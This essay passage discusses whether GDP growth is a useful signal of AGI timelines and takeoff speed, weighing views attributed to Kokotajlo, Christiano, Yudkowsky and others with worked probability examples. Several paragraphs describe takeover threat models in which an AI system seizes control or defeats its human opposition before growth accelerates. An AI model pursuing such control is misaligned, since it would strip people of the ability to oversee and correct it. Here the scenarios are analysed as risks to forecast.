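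Growth at this rate can't have lasted long in the past either. If we project it backwards for 2,000 years, total world output falls to less than a tenth of a cent a year. Karnofsky concludes that we live in an unusual period, which must end in an explosion, a slowdown or a collapse.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that continued 2% growth needs no explanation, but we can't use it to predict when growth will change. There are 820 decades in 8,200 years, so if the change were equally likely to come in any of them, the chance of it coming in the next one would be only about 0.12%. The argument also gives no reason to expect a boom rather than a slowdown, which could happen without AGI if population growth keeps falling.

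### The case against GDP as a measure

Kokotajlo argues that GDP is a poor measure of AI timelines for people who want to prevent a catastrophe, because they care most about the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk. AI could bring the world to that point before growth accelerates noticeably, which he defines as reaching about 9% a year or more. The abilities needed to take power may arrive before the abilities needed to raise output. Useful products can also take years to spread, while an AI system trying to seize control only has to overcome its opponents.

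Kokotajlo thinks predicting AI from GDP is like predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature, because faster growth would be an effect of AI progress. He gives European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't speed up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and other historical cases might suggest a different order of events.

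Kokotajlo makes a similar objection to using GDP to measure the speed of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it doubles in one. Kokotajlo describes a case in which people have years of warning from weaker AI systems, but those systems spread so slowly that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%. In another, a human-level AI system costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, which makes it too expensive to transform the economy quickly, but it is clever enough to defeat its opposition.

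Yudkowsky goes further and expects growth to look ordinary until AI is close to causing a catastrophe, partly because he thinks regulation will keep earlier systems out of much of the economy. Christiano expects growth to accelerate before then. He argues that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies can put each version to work months or years before a much better one exists.

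Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement determines how much we can learn about AGI timelines from ordinary growth. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2032, and growth then stays ordinary through 2030. On Yudkowsky's view, the chance of such growth might have been 90% if AGI is due by 2032 and 98% if it isn't, so the 30% should fall only to about 28%. On Christiano's view, the 90% might be 40%, and the 30% should fall to about 15%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same growth figures.

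O'Neill and colleagues criticise GDP for another reason, arguing that pursuing it damages the environment and does little for wellbeing once people have enough. This is a reason not to make growth a goal, but GDP could still be a useful indicator of AI's effect on the economy.

### What would count against a short timeline

If growth can stay ordinary until a catastrophe, a decade of 2% growth doesn't refute a short timeline. People who expect AGI soon mostly propose testing their view by tracking AI's abilities, as the AI Futures Project does with coding uplift and time horizons. If nobody slows AI development, Zvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

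Alexander names several problems that could delay AGI. AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where it has less training data. It might remain unable to learn continuously on the job. Or a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects. Tests of AI could detect the first two problems without any growth data.

A missed date should change people's minds, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher existing by the end of 2027 is 60% on one view and 5% on another. If none exists by then, that outcome had a 40% chance on the first view and a 95% chance on the second. The odds should shift towards the second view by a factor of about 2.4, so someone who began evenly divided would end up 70% confident in it. The missed date would be much less informative if AI development had been deliberately paused.

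In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who think AI is a normal technology, including him, prefer to look at market indicators, while people who expect limitless prosperity or the end of the world listen to the industry. One of his critics replied that measures of AI capability have grown exponentially and suggest very short timelines. If capabilities improve faster than firms can use them, each side can find support in its preferred evidence for years.

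Some people at AI companies do point to GDP. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports a lecture in which Clark said that "the singularity is here" and cited Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which US GDP reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. Anyone will be able to check that figure against official statistics, but Anthropic gave the scenario no probability, so it's unclear how much a lower actual GDP should count against Clark's view.
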